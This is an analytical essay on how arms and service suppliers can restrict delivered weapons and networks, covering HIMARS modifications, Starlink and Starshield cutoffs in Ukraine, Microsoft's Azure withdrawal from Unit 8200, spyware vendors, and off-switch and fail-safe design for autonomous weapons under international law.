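A supplier can also limit a weapon far more selectively. In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine 20 HIMARS, which are mobile launchers for guided rockets. Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn’t fire long-range missiles* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the United States had secretly modified the launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 186 miles. American officials said they wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia.

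Washington was refusing to give Ukraine any ATACMS at the time, so the modification to the HIMARS launchers made a difference only if Ukraine got long-range missiles elsewhere. LB.ua's *US modifies HIMARS provided to Ukraine* (2022) explains that the modification would have blocked those too, including any that Ukraine built itself. Because the United States had built the restriction into the launchers before handing them over, it could enforce it afterwards without sending a signal, withholding anything or knowing what the crews were doing.

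The restriction did not last. By April 2024 the United States had secretly sent ATACMS and Ukraine had fired them at Russian-held areas, according to ABC News' *Ukraine uses long-range missiles secretly provided by US to hit Russian-held areas*. Either the Americans had undone the modification or Ukraine was using launchers that never had it. Instead of relying on a technical block, the United States now required Ukraine to use the missiles only on its own territory. The Biden administration later allowed strikes inside Russia as well.

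Under President Trump, the Pentagon began to decide case by case on Ukrainian requests to strike inside Russia. Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, devised a review that gives Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the final say. In August 2025 The Kyiv Independent, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the review had stopped all ATACMS strikes on Russian territory since late spring. The review also covers weapons that depend on American intelligence, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Washington can therefore veto some strikes with missiles it did not supply.

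The veto does not seem to involve any lock on the missiles. Ukraine could presumably have fired one without asking, at the risk of losing American intelligence and the next shipment. Arms exporters have long had this leverage, but the United States now applies it to single targets. It can do so because Ukraine needs American help to find those targets. When Ukraine asks for that help, Washington learns about the strike in advance, which it never did through its routine end-use checks.

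Ukraine had already suddenly lost access to American data that spring. On 4 March, Wilk and Żochowski (2025) reported in *Americans suspend military aid to Ukraine* that Trump had suspended military aid the day before, and that deliveries would resume once he judged that Ukraine was committed to peace talks in good faith. By 5 March the United States had also stopped sending targeting data for HIMARS, according to an Economist journalist's post quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *US cuts off key channel for operation of Ukrainian HIMARS*. The launchers still worked, but their crews had less information about where to aim. The United States restored both aid and intelligence on 11 March, according to *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025).

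During those eight days, reports spread that Ukraine's F-16s had stopped working, according to the military news site SOFX. A Forbes article, summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025), gave a more plausible account. It said the United States had stopped supporting the fighters' radar jammers but could not simply turn the aircraft off. The jammers, carried in pods under the aircraft, have to match the frequencies of enemy radars. Russia keeps changing its radar frequencies slightly, and American specialists had been reprogramming the jammers to keep up. Without that help, Ukrainian News explained, pilots would be left with programs that might soon be obsolete.

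The Forbes article was not an official statement. The pause was so short that the pods may never have become far out of date, and there is no public evidence that Ukraine lost an aircraft because of it. The case is interesting because Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway had pledged the roughly 90 F-16s, yet the United States could still weaken the jets' defences by withholding its programmers.

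Europe might have been able to do more of this work itself. In 2024 an American squadron prepared another electronic warfare system, one that American forces do not use, for Ukraine's F-16s. The squadron needed two weeks to understand the system, relied on data from Denmark and Norway, and did part of the work in a partner country's laboratory. The allies already had much of what this job required. The Americans supplied experience from a wing that in 2022 was programming over 70 systems for more than 40 countries.

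### Slower than a switch, and harder to prove

Withholding parts and data puts pressure on a buyer over weeks or months, during which the buyer may give in, find other suppliers or finish the war. It cannot prevent an immediate attack. If an ally's F-35s are on the runway for a raid that Washington opposes, they will take off. Withholding support can therefore help a government change an ally's policy, but would be of little use for enforcing an end-use agreement strike by strike.

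A government can easily deny that it is withholding support. American squadrons also wait for parts, so a foreign customer whose order is late cannot readily tell whether the cause is a backlog or a decision in Washington. The Pentagon had been using an undisclosed review to block Ukrainian strikes for months when Trump said, on 21 August 2025, that Ukraine had "no chance of winning" if it could not attack Russia. The Wall Street Journal revealed the review two days later. But a government may want its pressure to be seen. Trump openly stopped aid to Ukraine in March 2025, because Ukraine could hardly meet his condition without knowing about it.

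A supplier can reverse a short cut-off simply by resuming deliveries. A long one would leave more to repair. Programmers can replace an old data file fairly quickly, but a squadron that has stripped half its jets for parts will need much longer to rebuild them.

A kill switch would have to sit inside every exported jet for decades, where the buyer's engineers might find it. Withholding support needs no such device and sometimes may not break a contract. Switzerland, for example, is buying its F-35s through a government-to-government sale, and the United States reserves the right to suspend such orders. But in TWZ's opinion, using the logistics network to ground a customer's jets would be a breach.

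Pistorius thought that stopping software updates would destroy trust in American weapons just as surely as disabling the jets. So far buyers have been more forgiving. Foreign sales of the F-35 kept growing after Turkey's expulsion. In March 2025 Portugal's defence minister expressed concern about American limits on use, maintenance and components, and Canada began to reconsider its order for 88 jets, of which it had firmly committed to 16. But in March 2026 the Dutch government told parliament that its support for the programme was undiminished (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders*, 2026). In June Finland bought American glide bombs for its F-35s. Großwald's *Finland Buys GBU-53/B SDB II StormBreaker Glide Bombs for Its 64 F-35As* (2026) criticised the purchase for deepening the country's reliance on a single supply chain.

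These buyers have few alternatives. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35, and no other Western stealth fighter is in large-scale production. Their industries are tied to the American market as well. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and only 26 per cent at home. Canadians were still arguing in October 2026, when Kauffmann (2026), in *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*, an opinion piece prompted by new limits on Ukraine's satellite links, asked whether Sweden's Gripen fighter would leave Canada less dependent on Washington. Turkey, meanwhile, has been negotiating to get back into the programme that expelled it, and in July 2026 Trump suggested that he might lift the ban on selling it the F-35, according to McIntyre (2026),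 in *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America’s premier fighter jet?*

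## Cutting off a connected service

The limits on Ukraine's satellite links that prompted Kauffmann's article took effect overnight, faster than any embargo on spare parts could. Ukraine's forces own their Starlink terminals, which are dishes about the size of a pizza box that a soldier can carry anywhere or bolt to a drone. But SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the satellites, and a terminal is useless unless SpaceX's network accepts it.

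### How a service switch works

A terminal has to identify itself before it can connect. In Ukraine, the owner registers a kit number, an antenna number and, if there is one, an account number, according to UNN's guide *Starlink Whitelist*. The provider's computers can compare those numbers with a list of approved terminals, and can also check the terminal's location and speed. If the terminal fails any of these checks, the network stops carrying its traffic.

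The check takes seconds, but updating the rules behind it can take longer. In February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX were updating their list of approved terminals once a day, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*.

A supplier that wants to restrict hardware the buyer owns outright has to build the restriction in before delivery, as the United States did with Ukraine's HIMARS launchers. The provider of a service can change the rules at any time, for one account or a whole province, and reverse the change the next day. Like a weapon with a permissive action link, a connected service works only with permission. But it needs that permission continuously, so the provider can also interrupt a mission that has already begun.

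### Kherson and Crimea, 2022

SpaceX switched Starlink on in Ukraine within hours of a minister's public request, two days after the Russian invasion of February 2022. By autumn, Ukrainian troops were using it to talk to their commanders, watch Russian positions by drone and aim artillery. Around 30 September, during a counteroffensive, the service failed near parts of the front.

Musk ordered the outage, according to an investigation by Reuters (2025). Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, in the south, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav because of the outage, though Ukraine later took the town anyway.

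SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not point to an error. Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The outage is hard to doubt because several people near the front described it, although one remembered it lasting several hours and another several days. The evidence for the order is weaker because it comes from three anonymous sources, but their accounts agree. The sources thought Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a worry that some American officials shared.

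People often confuse this with a story about Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, to stop a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active, and that he had turned down an emergency request to activate it. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes a later post in which Isaacson conceded that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage. Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* reports a different correction from the Washington Post, which had printed an extract from the book. The Post said Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began. Under either correction, Musk did not cut the link during the attack.

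Declining to extend a service is much like declining to sell a weapon, which suppliers have always been free to do. If Reuters is right, however, the Kherson cutoff was remote disablement in the middle of a battle.

The decision also seems to have been Musk's own. He had talked with senior Biden administration officials for weeks beforehand, but Reuters did not report that any of them asked for a shut-off. Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon in a panic learned very little. Paying for the equipment does not seem to give a government much influence either. By 2025 Poland had bought about half of Ukraine's terminals and was paying for their subscriptions, but SpaceX still ran the network.

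In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract to pay for Ukraine's Starlink coverage. SpaceX also developed a military version of Starlink, called Starshield. A congressional aide says in the Associated Press's *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) that Starshield was created partly because of worries in Congress about Musk's control of Starlink.

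### Blocking Russia's terminals

Russian forces were using Starlink too. American sanctions forbid its sale to Russia, but smugglers brought in thousands of terminals through Central Asia (Thubron, 2026, *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff*). Russian troops used them first for communications at the front and then to steer attack drones, which Ukraine could no longer stop by jamming their radio signals. On 26 January 2026, one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours (Khimich, 2026, *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*).

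Ukraine and SpaceX responded with a speed rule and a whitelist. Under the speed rule, terminals in Ukraine rebooted if they moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes. Since February, a terminal anywhere in Ukraine has worked only if its numbers are on the whitelist, which the Ukrainian government compiles and SpaceX enforces.

The rules are meant to make bulk registration difficult. A private person can register one terminal without presenting it, or up to three by bringing them to a government service centre. An ordinary company can register up to ten, and a company that the state classes as critical can register any number. Soldiers register separately through the military's Delta software, and can list terminals they bought themselves without signing them over to their unit (UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*).

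The cut-off came in the early hours of 5 February. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called it a "catastrophe" for the enemy and said that Russian command and control had collapsed. Russian military bloggers confirmed that the terminals had failed. But Ukrainian officers interviewed for the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* were more cautious. A marine officer said the assaults had slowed but not stopped, and the chief of staff of the Azov Corps had noticed no difference. A drone operator expected the block to buy "a few weeks". These were first impressions, but they suggest that Beskrestnov exaggerated.

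The block also affected some Ukrainian units, though nobody has published a count. Tetiana Chornovol, a combat officer, wrote that two of her positions had lost communications (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Beskrestnov acknowledged that soldiers who had not yet submitted their private terminals were having problems.

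Russian forces fell back on radio and cable links, which were slower or less convenient, and advertised for people inside Ukraine to register terminals in their own names. This seems to have worked on some scale, because Khimich reports that one Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. The list identifies the terminal but not the person holding it. Khimich argues that no network open to millions of civilians can reliably keep an enemy out. Ukraine evidently thinks an imperfect list is better than none, and was still adjusting the registration form at the end of November, according to 24 Канал's *В Украине упростили регистрацию Starlink с помощью нового KFV-номера* (2026).

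### The speed cap of October 2026

By autumn, ordinary Starlink terminals on Ukrainian drones worked only up to about 160 km/h, so crews of faster drones used Starshield. On the night of 13 October, Starshield also began to drop out above that speed. In a post quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), Beskrestnov wrote that the armed forces had no warning and that several missions failed.

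A drone that exceeds the cap can keep flying, but its operator may lose contact with it. Troops with stationary terminals hardly noticed the change. The cap mainly hurt interceptor drones, which have to catch jet-powered Russian drones, and strike drones built for missions of 50 to 200 kilometres. Over the summer, Ukraine had sometimes launched more than 50 of these strike drones a day against Russian supply lines. The cap ended that campaign "effectively at the flip of a switch", according to Stefan Korshak of the Kyiv Post, quoted in TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026).

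Washington was pressing Kyiv at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and President Zelensky saw the cap as retaliation for his refusal. The cap would have been a poor way to block the strikes. Beskrestnov said the drones used for them do not rely on Starlink and fly at only 70 to 90 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). If the cap was a response to the strikes, it could work only as pressure on Kyiv, and its harm fell partly on Ukraine's air defences.

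Nobody has accepted responsibility for limiting Ukraine's use of Starshield. Musk wrote that the American government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the President decide any limits. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times). The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order himself after speaking with members of the administration, including President Trump. Both reports may be true if someone in the White House asked and Musk agreed. Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the reports of a White House order false.

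Full speed returned on 24 October. Musk then admitted that SpaceX had slowed commercial Starlink, saying Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using it for attacks. Ukraine denied this. Musk still denied responsibility for Starshield. Nine senators from both parties had asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but the office replied that the Air Force was better placed to answer.

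The cap came back in November. A Ukrainian official cited in Katola (2026), *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, said that every Starshield mission was failing by the cap's third day. SpaceX insisted that nothing had changed. Normal service resumed later that month over Ukrainian-controlled territory, but not over Russian-occupied land. Zelensky complained that this partly recognised the occupied land as no longer Ukrainian.

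Even the status of Ukraine's Starshield contract is in dispute. A senior Ukrainian diplomat said in November that the agreement with Washington would expire in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*, 2026). On 2 December Rubio said the Starshield contracts were not yet in force (Voice of America, *Рубіо*). The day before, a NATO official had admitted that the alliance could not work out who was making the decisions.

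Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argues that Starshield is a service the government has bought, and that SpaceX's ownership of the satellites doesn't give it the right to alter that service alone. In a letter to Musk, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026), he asks who made the changes. Three other members of Congress had already asked the White House for the instructions and the chain of command, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Presumably someone changed a setting, and SpaceX or the Pentagon has a record of it.

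### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft, by contrast, announced what it was cutting off and why. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Much of the archive was in a data centre in the Netherlands, and sources in the unit said the archive had been used to help prepare air strikes.

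Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story. The evidence included figures on the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned but kept its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity.

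The investigators did not listen to any calls or open any stored files, because Microsoft promises customers not to look at their data. They worked from the company's own records, such as accounts and emails, which can show that a customer has bought an enormous amount of storage but not what is in it. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources that Microsoft could not have used. In May, before the story appeared, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. Without the leak, Microsoft would probably not have acted. A supplier may see even less of what happens to an AI model on a military's classified network.

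The unit had time to prepare. According to the Guardian, it moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the withdrawal did not damage the military's capabilities. An official has reason to say this, but it is plausible for the data, since a customer that has already copied its data needs only another data centre. The unit would still have had to rebuild whatever it had made with Microsoft's AI tools, and there is no public evidence of how hard that was.

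### Spyware customers

Companies that sell phone-hacking software to governments also claim to cut off customers who abuse it. They can do so because Apple and Google keep closing the security holes the software relies on, and customers need the maker to find new ones.

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, said in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp that it had disconnected ten government customers for abuse. The figure became public in November 2024, when the court unsealed documents. NSO generally keeps its customers' names secret, so outsiders cannot easily check what each one did, for how long, or whether NSO later reconnected it.

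Paragon, another Israeli-founded company, had a more public dispute with Italy. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users, among them the Italian journalist Francesco Cancellato, that they had been targeted with Paragon's spyware. Paragon's contracts with Italy soon ended. Paragon said it withdrew when the authorities declined its offer to help establish whether its system had been used against Cancellato. Italian officials said that both sides had agreed to end the contracts, and that they had refused the offer for security reasons.

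The Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee found that the intelligence services had spied on migrant-rescue activists with legal authorisation, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. According to the committee, the records of each use are stored on the customer's server, where Paragon cannot access them. If so, Paragon could end the contracts but could not prove abuse without the suspected customer's help.

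In 2015, intruders published the internal emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. The emails confirmed that the company had suspended Ethiopia as a customer after Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had used the spyware against Ethiopian journalists abroad. But they also showed staff discussing a new contract with Ethiopia a few weeks after the suspension.

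### Speed, precision and who decides

All of these suppliers could cut a customer off quickly once they had decided to, but finding out about the abuse took time. Microsoft needed a newspaper investigation and then another seven weeks, whereas Musk could act on Kherson at once because he was not trying to establish whether anyone had broken a rule.

A supplier can target a cutoff only by what it can observe. Microsoft could single out individual subscriptions and SpaceX can single out a single terminal, but neither can observe what the customer is trying to do. A rule based on speed or location therefore treats an interceptor protecting a power station the same as a drone on its way to bomb a fuel train, if both fly fast enough over the same area.

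The whitelist is the only case in which a government publicly adopted the rule before the supplier enforced it, and there Ukraine was acting against enemy terminals on its own territory. No government is known to have ordered Microsoft's withdrawal. Italy's parliament examined the Paragon affair after the spying, and Congress is still asking about Starshield. American arms law requires a formal finding before a buyer is penalised. A service contract may not require one, although Himes believes that SpaceX's contract did not let the company act alone.

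The effect of a cutoff also depends on the customer's alternatives. Unit 8200 could move its archive elsewhere, but Ukraine cannot easily replace a network of more than 11,000 satellites. In November, Ukrainian forces used an Israeli satellite service, HiSKY, to attack a bridge between Russia and Crimea. HiSKY needs specialist operators, so Ukraine will probably save it for its most valuable missions. The European Union does not expect to have its own constellation before 2029.

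## The operator's own off switch

A Ukrainian crew that lost contact with a drone because of SpaceX's speed cap could no longer call it off. Whoever ordered the cap may not have meant to take away the crew's own off switch.

An operator's off switch, such as the abort button on a loitering munition, lets the armed force that launched a weapon stop it before it strikes. The switch gives the supplier no power over the buyer, so it attracts much less hostility than a kill switch does. The American government doesn't want any company to be able to disable the AI its forces depend on, but it requires its own operators to be able to deactivate their autonomous weapons.

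### The duty to call off an attack

The legal basis for this requirement is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". The same applies if the target turns out to have special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, considers a similar duty to be customary law that binds everyone. In the ICRC's version, each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel such an attack.

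Neither rule obliges a state to build weapons that it can recall. A gunner cannot call back a shell, and operators could not redirect early versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile after launch. The version that entered service in 2004 has a satellite link that lets a controller send it to a different target. States did not treat the older missiles as unlawful for lacking this link.

To cancel an attack, someone has to learn that it has gone wrong and reach the weapon in time. A shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, which leaves little time for either. A loitering munition may circle for half an hour, during which a family can walk into the yard where a military truck is parked. If the munition sends back pictures, its operator can see the family and must abort. If it sends nothing, the danger may never "become apparent" to anyone, and on a narrow reading of the rule, the duty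 to cancel never arises.

It would be perverse if an army could reduce its legal duties by buying weapons that give it less information. Other parts of Article 57 partly close this gap by requiring the people planning an attack to check the target and to choose weapons that minimize civilian harm. A commander who launches a munition that nobody can recall therefore needs good reason to think the attack will still be lawful when the munition strikes, which is harder to know on a longer flight.

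To make such predictions easier, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and is back in ordinary service before the weapon arrives. A tank will almost certainly still be a military target in half an hour, so the attacker has less need to recall the weapon, but the limit does not protect civilians who have moved close to the tank in the meantime.

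### What armed forces have promised

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has the most detailed requirements. It calls for clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. It also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to break off or get further input from an operator. This second requirement matters more when the communications link is down, because the weapon has to stop without anyone telling it to. Senior officials check these features before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

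These rules come from the January 2023 version, the latest listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The White House's deadline for a new version passed in early September 2026.

NATO adopted a principle called governability in its 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence. Members undertake to use AI so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, contains nearly the same commitment. Both commitments resemble an ethical principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Neither commitment is legally binding or limits how long a system may take to stop after the command.

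These two commitments also cover less than Article 57, because they apply only when a system misbehaves. A munition that correctly identifies a military truck and dives at it is behaving as intended even if children have just climbed onto the back, but the law still requires the operator to call it off. A designer who read only the policies might build a system that detects software faults very well but gives the operator no live picture of the target.

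An off switch matters more as people make fewer of the initial choices. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes humans as initiating actions today, but it foresees systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

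An operator who only monitors an attack can do little except stop it, and may have too little time or information to judge when to do so. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers could have held their fire, but they had only moments to decide and saw no good reason on their screens to doubt the classification.

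### Deactivation in the Geneva talks

China has gone further than most in making termination part of the test for a ban. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five traits of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: lethality, no human control throughout its task, no way to terminate it once started, indiscriminate killing, and the ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper defines an acceptable weapon as one that people can suspend at any time.

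On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five traits. A manufacturer could then escape the ban by fitting an off switch, whether or not the switch would work under jamming. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so the ban would require China to give up very little.

The paper was a contribution to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked on autonomous weapons under the treaty from 2024 to 2026. Its draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that countries should make sure that people can switch such weapons off in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. It also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including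 through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention.

The "and/or" in the deactivation clause allows two different designs. One weapon might have a link through which a soldier can stop it at any moment. Another might have no link and destroy itself after 20 minutes. Both would satisfy the draft, although the second offers no way to cancel an attack during those 20 minutes.

The clause was still in the draft when the experts met for their last session. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the meeting on 1 September, lists the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the measures states should keep. Two days later, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair moved the paragraphs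 on the human role into informal talks. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September.

Russia and the United States obtained several cuts to the report before the talks ended. It lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The list does not include deactivation, which is some evidence, though not proof, that the deactivation clause survived. Losing the references to design could matter either way, because an army can order its crews to abort unlawful attacks at any time, but the crews can comply only if the weapon's designers have given them the means.

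Several governments also stated for the record that they thought the text committed them to little. Türkiye said on the final day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia later told delegates that each state should decide what form human control takes (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Under either interpretation, a weapon that keeps operating after losing its link to the operator could be acceptable.

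The report does contain a working description of an autonomous weapon, which earlier rounds had failed to agree on. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and whichever weapon is nearest attacks. The members of such a network may change from one attack to the next, which makes it harder to say what an off switch should disable. If an officer disables one drone, the network may pass the same target to another, so the officer also needs a way to cancel the target.

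In November the treaty's review conference had to decide how to act on the report, and talks ran into 21 November. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and under the convention's consensus rule any member can block a proposal (The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). The members agreed that the experts should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Until at least 2028, then, probably no treaty will specifically require an autonomous weapon to have an off switch, and armies will work from Article 57 and their own policies.

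### What a weapon does when it loses its link

With any off switch that works by radio, the command may not arrive. The enemy may be jamming the signal, a hill may be blocking it, or the satellite company may have changed a setting. The weapon's software usually cannot distinguish between these causes. It detects only that no valid signal has arrived for a certain number of seconds, then puts the weapon into whatever fail-safe state the designers chose.

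The simplest option is for a weapon to continue its mission when it loses contact with its operator. This makes sense for a missile aimed at a bunker, and it means the enemy cannot stop the attack by jamming alone. The drawback is that nobody can intervene if something changes. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan. The drone flew on towards the border with Tajikistan, and an American fighter had to shoot it.

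Continuing can also mean different things depending on whether a person has already picked the target. Under the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications could still attack a target or specific group of targets that an operator had selected, but it could not find new ones. The chair of the Geneva talks made a similar distinction on the last day, between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a category of targets from which the weapon itself picks.

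A weapon can instead loiter, circling or climbing until the signal returns. This works well for brief interruptions, but it uses fuel, and a drone circling within range of a jammer is likely to be within range of guns too. The information behind its orders also gets older while it waits. Designers still have to decide what the weapon does when its fuel runs low.

Large reusable drones are normally programmed to fly home along a preset route if they lose their control link. This saves an expensive aircraft and takes its weapons away from the target. But an enemy who knows about the routine can send a whole squadron home by jamming the link, and a drone that navigates by satellite may not find its way if the enemy jams those signals too. A returning drone may also lead the enemy to its base. The routine can also fail. In August 2010 a software fault stopped a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned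 helicopter, from returning to its airfield after it lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. Most loitering munitions cannot return at all because they have no way to land.

Boats and ground vehicles can idle, but fixed-wing aircraft cannot. Idling probably puts bystanders at the least risk of all the options, and it lets the operator resume the mission if the signal comes back. But a drifting boat obstructs other traffic and is easy to steal. In August 2022 an Iranian naval vessel towed an unarmed American drone boat in the Gulf and released it only after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. If the boat had carried missiles or an up-to-date recognition model, even a few hours in Iranian hands could have been damaging.

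Self-destruction keeps the weapon out of enemy hands and definitively ends the attack, but it is irreversible. If a munition destroys itself whenever it loses its signal for a minute, an enemy with a jammer can use up the stock, and friendly interference could do the same. Wreckage and possibly explosives will fall on whoever is below. Disarming the warhead first reduces the danger but leaves more for the enemy to recover. No such mechanism works every time, as the makers of self-destructing mines have found.

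Designers can combine these states. A munition might turn back if it loses contact on the way out, circle for two minutes if it loses contact over the target area, and continue if it loses contact seconds from impact on a target its operator has already approved. An army would then have to train its crews to know which state applies when, since a soldier who wrongly believes a silent drone is harmless might walk up to it.

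### Limits set before launch

If nobody can contact a weapon in flight, limits on time and area have to partly replace the off switch. Suppose a munition flying at 100 km/h loses contact with 30 minutes of fuel left. With no other limit, it could strike anywhere within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres, or roughly three times the size of Luxembourg. If it must disarm itself after three minutes without a signal, the distance shrinks to five kilometres and the area, which grows with the square of the flight time, shrinks to about 79 square kilometres.

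For a weapon without a link, a short limit of this kind is the closest thing to a recall. But someone has to choose the limit before launch, when they know less than an observer over the target would know later. The limit can keep a munition away from the next town, but it cannot prevent it from hitting an ambulance that enters the permitted area.

### Why jamming favours weapons without a link

Armies in Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones, so a drone that depends on radio often fails as it approaches its target, where the jamming is strongest. Manufacturers have responded by having onboard software control the last part of the attack. In the most limited version, known as terminal guidance, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it and flies the final stretch, even if the pilot loses the video feed.

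A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot may be unable to cancel the attack during that time, but many artillery shells are in flight for longer. There seems little reason for the law to treat the drone more severely than the shell if a person chose the target and the software does not lose that target and lock on to something else.

A drone that searches for targets without a link to its operator is a different case. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses an onboard computer to find and choose its own targets. By September 2026 Human Rights Watch was citing growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* named Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where their use was causing alarm. Such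 reports need careful reading, because a drone that strikes after its video has gone dead looks much the same from the ground whether its pilot or its software chose the target, and both armies have reasons to exaggerate what their own or the enemy's technology can do.

Armies can counter jamming without making their drones autonomous. Since 2024 both sides have flown many drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Radio jamming has no effect on the fibre, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the last moment. But the spool is heavy, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the range, often to 10 or 20 kilometres. Fibre therefore preserves the operator's off switch in short-range attacks, but it is of little use for a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres, or for dozens that have to manoeuvre around one another.

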